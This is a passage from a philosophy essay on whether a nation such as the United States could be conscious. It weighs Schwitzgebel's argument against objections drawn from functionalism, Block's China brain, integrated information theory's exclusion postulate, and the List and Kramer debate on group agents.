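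The opening examples mainly show that the country has capable parts. Any army can steer round a mountain, whatever the rest of the nation is like. Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that people also use specialised parts to avoid obstacles, and that the army is there only because a government chose the war and taxpayers paid for it. But this shows a chain of command, in which a few people set a goal and others pursue it.

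Westward expansion involved far more people, but it is harder to say that the country as a whole had a goal. Many settlers wanted land for themselves, and a population can spread without anything aiming to spread it. However, the government bought territory, gave land to settlers and sent soldiers when Native Americans resisted, which looks more like persistence towards a goal.

The reaction to the attacks of 2001 is probably the best example. Attacks in a few places changed what police forces, airlines, Congress and families did across the country, and these changes affected one another.

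Some of Schwitzgebel's examples of self-monitoring are weak too. When Congress passes a resolution declaring that Americans love apple pie, the resolution describes the country but has few consequences, like the machine that logs its temperature and never uses the log. The census is a better example because the count determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The unemployment rate, which Schwitzgebel mentions only as something the country can report, is better still. The Federal Reserve considers it when setting interest rates, which affect borrowing and hiring, and therefore the next unemployment figure. This feedback loop is like the heating controller's, but larger and much less reliable.

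A single agency does the measuring in each case, but this doesn't disqualify the country. On Lau's theory, one mechanism in the prefrontal cortex does the monitoring for a whole person. The monitoring counts if its result affects the rest of the system, as the results of the census and the unemployment survey do.

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about goals in general. List defines an agent as a system that has states representing its surroundings, has states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Two people carrying a piano downstairs don't form a new agent, since their individual intentions explain everything they do. But economists successfully treat firms as agents with beliefs and desires, and List thinks we should normally believe in the things our best theories refer to. He also counts entire nation states as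 group agents.

List also thinks groups can literally be aware of things, in the sense of having information they can use and report. He says even sleep and waking make sense for a group. For example, his university shuts down over a holiday and "wakes up" only in an emergency, such as a scandal in the press. Yet he denies that any of this shows that groups have experiences to a significant degree. His view can be right only if a group could meet the conditions about goals and self-monitoring without this settling whether it has experiences.

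### Speed and likeness

In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), Schwitzgebel reported that about half of the prominent materialists he corresponded with did not rule out a conscious United States. Others raised objections that differ in how much they would exclude.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that human consciousness depends on fast, precisely timed activity across the brain, and that it stays in the head because the connections between a brain and its surroundings are too slow. Clark was probably thinking only of people and similar animals, but someone could object that every conscious being must meet this requirement and that the United States would not.

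Schwitzgebel replies by imagining planet-sized aliens whose signals take hours but who otherwise behave as intelligently as we do. It seems arbitrary to deny them experiences because they are slow. This is a good answer to a requirement about speed alone, but it doesn't address the difference in organisation between such an alien and a country. A slow alien is slow throughout, so its parts affect one another in the same pattern as ours do. In a country, the members think quickly but exchange information slowly. A voter has many thoughts between elections, and most of them never reach anyone else.

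Dennett's more practical objection was that calling the United States conscious is unhelpful, because the word encourages us to imagine something much more like a person than a country is. Schwitzgebel answers that the country does more things than any person does, and that we can use the word carefully. If the United States is angry, it doesn't feel blood rushing to its head, and we can say that enforcing an embargo may feel like something without claiming to know what. This deals with the risk of misunderstanding, but caution about the word gives us no additional reason to believe that enforcing the embargo feels like anything.

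### Parts that know about the whole

The philosopher Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations come from its citizens. A column of mercury represents temperature only because we use it as a thermometer, so calling it one doesn't make it conscious. Dretske called such representations conventional, and held that a conscious being needs natural ones. The official American position on another country's weapons programme seems to depend similarly on what people think and intend.

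Schwitzgebel agrees that outside users can't make something conscious by interpreting it. But he argues that Americans are parts of the United States, and that an animal's representations also depend on what its parts do. He also objects that, under Dretske's rule, you might lose consciousness if you inhaled a microscopic person who took over a small job in your brain. You would behave exactly as before, but one of your parts would now have intentions of its own.

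Kammerer proposed a narrower rule to avoid this result. Suppose a whole has the kind of organisation that would normally make it conscious. According to his rule, as Schwitzgebel quotes it, the whole is still not conscious if both of these conditions hold:

- At least one part plays a role that requires it to have conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do.
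- Without parts in roles of this kind, the whole would lose the organisation that would normally make it conscious.

The rule seems to exclude the United States, because a diplomat has to think about the country in order to speak for it. It allows antheads to be conscious, since their insects can do their work without thinking about the anthead. It also allows you to remain conscious after inhaling the microscopic person, if that person only imitates a neuron. And it fits our judgement about a car and its driver, who together steer round obstacles and reach their destination. We explain this by saying that the driver is conscious, without adding another mind for the two combined.

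Schwitzgebel replies with the example of Leo, who manages video from an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday Leo doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on working. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose sight of the trench. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that reason. If Leo's role "requires" thoughts about the group only on Wednesday, the group stops seeing the trench that day and starts again on Thursday, though it processes the same video throughout.

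Kammerer could say that the role never requires such thoughts, because Leo managed without them on Monday. Schwitzgebel thinks this reply makes the rule too hard to apply. Kammerer already accepts that a system can play a complicated role without being conscious, so perhaps something with no conscious thoughts about the country could do even the diplomat's job.

Kammerer also appeals to simplicity, arguing that we should attribute consciousness to something only when the mental states of other subjects don't already explain its behaviour. But we could in principle explain a person's behaviour by describing their cells, and we don't conclude from this that the person has no experiences. Explaining behaviour at the level of the group is also sometimes simpler. For example, an army may land on a particular beach because it offers the clearest route to the capital, and an account of every soldier's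 motives would be much longer.

Kammerer can answer that cells, unlike soldiers, presumably have no mental states. This difference makes his appeal to simplicity more reasonable than the comparison with cells suggests. He would still need to explain why a part's knowledge of the whole should prevent the whole from having experiences. We can explain the country's behaviour without assuming that it has experiences, which is a reason not to assume them but doesn't show that they are absent.

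### Who does the thinking?

Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because most of the cognitive work happens within its people rather than in the relations between them. To illustrate this, Schwitzgebel describes a "two-seater homunculus", a creature that behaves like one intelligent being but has, instead of a brain, two tiny people who control it together by talking very fast. It plausibly contains two streams of experience and no third one.

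Schwitzgebel argues that the objection needs two strong claims, that the country has no complex abilities that come mainly from relations between people and that no conscious being could get the relevant abilities mainly from its parts. But a rabbit may be a counterexample to the second claim, because it may detect a snake largely through its visual system, which then passes the result to the rest of the brain. Global workspace theory describes much of the mind this way. Schwitzgebel also thinks that two people talking are too unlike a country of 300 million for a judgement about one to apply to the other.

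These replies show that the objection is inconclusive, but the rabbit is less like the country than they suggest. A rabbit's visual system may recognise a snake, but it can't weigh the danger against hunger and decide to run. A single American can recognise a threat, compare possible responses, choose one and explain the choice. The country adds scale, specialised skills and a longer memory, but its members already have most of its intelligence.

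A market can arrive at a price for wheat without anyone calculating it, and that price responds to more information than any single trader has. Examples like this are the best evidence that the United States processes information in ways that don't merely repeat what its members do. It is hard to say whether these processes together match the abilities of a rabbit.

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, John Gregg described the step from a person to a country as an "integration bottleneck", and asked how narrow the bottleneck would have to become before a functionalist denied that the country was conscious. By the standard that Schwitzgebel and Nelson applied to their linked robots, Americans look like many separate minds, because people nearly always have to interpret what others tell them before acting on it. Someone could still count the country as an additional mind, but the links between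 Americans look much more like conversation than like the links within one brain.

### The nation of China

Ned Block, who invented Blockhead, also devised the best-known example of a group that imitates a mind. He imagined arranging the people of China into a network with the same functional organisation as a human brain. With 1.4 billion people and 10^11 neurons, each person would play the part of about 70 neurons. Block thought it absurd that this network would have experiences, and concluded that functional organisation isn't enough for a mind. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about beer cans, wire and windmills, however cleverly they were connected.

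Block's China example and the United States example test different claims. In Block's example, the population of China exactly copies the organisation of a brain at some level of description, and the people need not understand what they are doing. The objections from Dretske, Kammerer and Chalmers therefore have much less force against it. The United States has only the general features that materialists consider important, without copying any brain, and its members use their full intelligence. A functionalist who accepted that Block's China was conscious could still deny that the United States is, because functionalism requires the right organisation and not just a complicated one.

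Schwitzgebel replies that Block and Searle need to say what neurons have that people with telephones lack. Neither claims that only neurons can produce consciousness. Searle allows that a very different material could produce consciousness if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he doesn't explain how to recognise those powers. Common sense may exclude the beer cans, but it presumably accepts that intelligent Martians without neurons could be conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks the only well-developed accounts of what makes brains special rely on features such as integrated information and self-monitoring, which the United States appears to share.

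IIT's proponents could accept the challenge, because their theory is about more than a system's function. They would ask how the people physically affect one another, which could be quite different from how the parts of a brain do, even if the two networks had the same function. Under another of the theory's rules, a group could also lack experiences despite having a high score.

### The exclusion postulate

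Under the exclusion postulate, part of IIT since 2012, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems can have an experience. Suppose each American scores 100 for integration and the country scores 5. The people then have experiences and the country doesn't, although an isolated system with a score of 5 would. If the country's score rose to 101, the country would have an experience and its people would have none.

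The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar exception in his version of functionalism. He held that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can feel pain separately, because he wanted to exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". He gave no further argument for this exception.

Tononi appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things exist than we need to, and finds it implausible that two people in conversation would create a third consciousness. Schwitzgebel answers that Tononi can't easily appeal to plausibility when his own theory attributes experiences to photodiodes. The razor is also hard to apply to parts and wholes, since we don't usually deny that a hydrogen atom exists just because we have already counted its proton and electron.

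Tononi and Koch also rely on the axiom that each experience is definite. In *What it might be like to be a group agent* (*Neuroethics*, 2021), Kramer accepts this axiom but denies that it rules out conscious groups. Two people can watch the same scene and each have a definite experience of it. A group could likewise have its own definite experience, with different contents from those of its members' experiences. The axiom implies that each experience has boundaries, but a further argument is needed to show that the boundaries of two subjects can't overlap.

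#### The last ballot

Schwitzgebel's main counterexample is an election. He argues that with enough ballot measures and the right organisation, an electorate could integrate more information than a human brain. The exclusion postulate would then imply that every voter had lost consciousness. This would happen at an exact point, because the electorate either integrates more information than a brain or does not. The discovery of one more postal ballot might make every voter unconscious, though they would go on talking about their experiences as before.

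An ordinary election couldn't do this. Votes pass from the voters to a total, and nothing returns to the voters during the count, so the system scores 0, like the download. Adding ballot measures wouldn't raise the score on its own, because the score depends on the weakest division of the system. The electorate would need something like running totals that continually changed how people voted, arranged so that no group of voters was nearly independent of the rest. IIT doesn't seem to rule out such an arrangement, so the example works as an objection in principle.

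IIT's proponents could accept this result, as they do for a one-way machine that wrongly claims to have experiences. Unlike in that case, however, the cause here lies outside the people affected. A surgeon who examined one voter's brain before and after the last ballot might find no difference, even though, according to the theory, the voter had stopped feeling anything.

### Do groups integrate enough?

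List argues that groups would have little or no consciousness under IIT even without exclusion. He uses the same early form of the cut test as Aaronson, and his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for a high level of consciousness. He thinks the Φ of a real group would be far below that of a rat or mouse. He gives three reasons, and Kramer disputes each.

#### Separate departments

Large organisations have departments that depend more on their own members than on one another, so cutting the connections between departments would lose little. Kramer agrees about everyday work in a company, where publicity staff don't need to know what recruitment staff are doing. But he argues that the company's larger decisions combine information from all of its departments, as the brain combines the results of circuits that each detect something simple, such as a line. He adds that some groups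 are much more tightly connected, such as a platoon, whose soldiers constantly tell one another where the enemy is and how many supplies are left.

The examples of American goal-directed behaviour support List here, because most of them involved one or two agencies acting with little influence from the rest of the country. A platoon may be better integrated than a department, but it is a much smaller group, and its success doesn't raise the nation's integration score.

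#### A random director

List also considers the people at the top, such as a board of directors. He thinks that if a random process replaced some of them, the others would keep the organisation running reasonably well, which suggests that they don't depend much on one another. Kramer replies that if one player in a tennis doubles pair started moving at random, the other would have to cover the whole court.

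List's reason seems weak even for the board. Suppose nine directors decide by majority vote. Eight of them can vote in 256 ways, which the early cut test treats as equally likely, and they split four against four in 70 of these. The ninth vote therefore decides the result about 27 per cent of the time. A random director would make a considerable difference to what the board did even if the company survived, so the company's survival would not show that the board was poorly integrated.

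#### Thinking within and between people

List's remaining reason, which Chalmers suggested, is that most of the processing happens within individuals. Kramer points to couples who rely on each other to remember different things, and to groups whose best ideas come from combining several people's suggestions. These cases show that links between people can matter a great deal for a task, but not that more information is integrated between two people than within either of their brains, which each have billions of neurons.

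Kramer's reply also changes what IIT measures. He counts information relevant to what the group is trying to do, but IIT measures how a system's parts affect one another, regardless of the task. His version is closer to Schwitzgebel's condition about goals than to Tononi's theory. Kramer makes a good case that some group could be integrated enough to be conscious, which is all he claims to show. His argument leaves List's estimate for actual countries mostly intact, although nobody has calculated an IIT score for a country or a mouse.

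#### What a group's experience might be like

If groups have experiences, Kramer expects the experiences to be brief and tied to particular tasks. A company might be conscious only during working hours. A platoon might see and hear through its members but have no sense of touch, because soldiers don't usually need to tell one another what they are touching. If one soldier heard a loud noise and another heard nothing, the platoon would probably hear the noise, since its safety depends on responding to it.

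The philosopher Sam Coleman raises a form of the combination problem when he argues that points of view can't combine. Suppose one person sees only red and another sees only blue. A subject who saw both colours would have neither of the original points of view, because each of those excluded the other colour. Kramer replies that a group can use altered versions of its members' experiences while leaving the members' own experiences unchanged. This makes a group subject easier to conceive, but it doesn't explain how communication between people would create one.

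The answer could have practical consequences. List thinks we should hold an oil company responsible for a spill but shouldn't give it the rights of a person, partly because it lacks significant experience. Kramer considers the philosopher Baddorf's argument that only something conscious can be accountable. If Baddorf is right, a company without experiences can't be accountable for the spill, though its directors still could be.

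### Insufficient conditions or an unreliable intuition

If the United States meets the conditions about goals and self-monitoring but experiences nothing, then those conditions aren't sufficient for consciousness, even together with a huge exchange of information. This is consistent with Schwitzgebel's remarks about the download, but it would undermine his argument about the country, which treats such features as good evidence that a system is conscious. The country would have to lack something else that consciousness requires. Based on the objections, this might be closer integration between its parts or a larger share of the thinking taking place between them.

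The United States might also meet the conditions only in a weak sense. The census and the Federal Reserve involve real self-monitoring, but it is unclear whether they are sophisticated in the way Schwitzgebel had in mind. His comparison with small mammals doesn't settle this, because each has abilities the other lacks, such as a country's ability to count its residents and a hamster's ability to flinch.

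The other possibility is that the country is conscious and our reaction to the idea is mistaken. List cites a study by Knobe and Prinz in which people readily attributed intentions to groups but were much less willing to attribute feelings to them. He also cites Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian, who found that the intuition that groups feel nothing depends to some extent on culture. If so, the intuition is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good theory. Schwitzgebel argues that we shouldn't assume the country lacks experience without independent grounds.

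He allows that we could accept his conclusion, give up materialism, or look for a better materialist theory that excludes the United States for a good reason. He prefers "some indecisive superposition" of the three.

If we can't trust our intuition that a country feels nothing, it is unclear why we should trust the intuition behind Schwitzgebel's premises, that supersquids and antheads feel something. He has another argument for alien consciousness: it would be a remarkable coincidence if, of all the intelligent beings the universe might contain, only those with neurons had experiences. This argument is strongest for beings that discuss their own dreams and pains without having learned to do so from us. The United States issues many statements about itself, but a person writes each of them, so a statement that the country was conscious would be evidence only of what its author believed.
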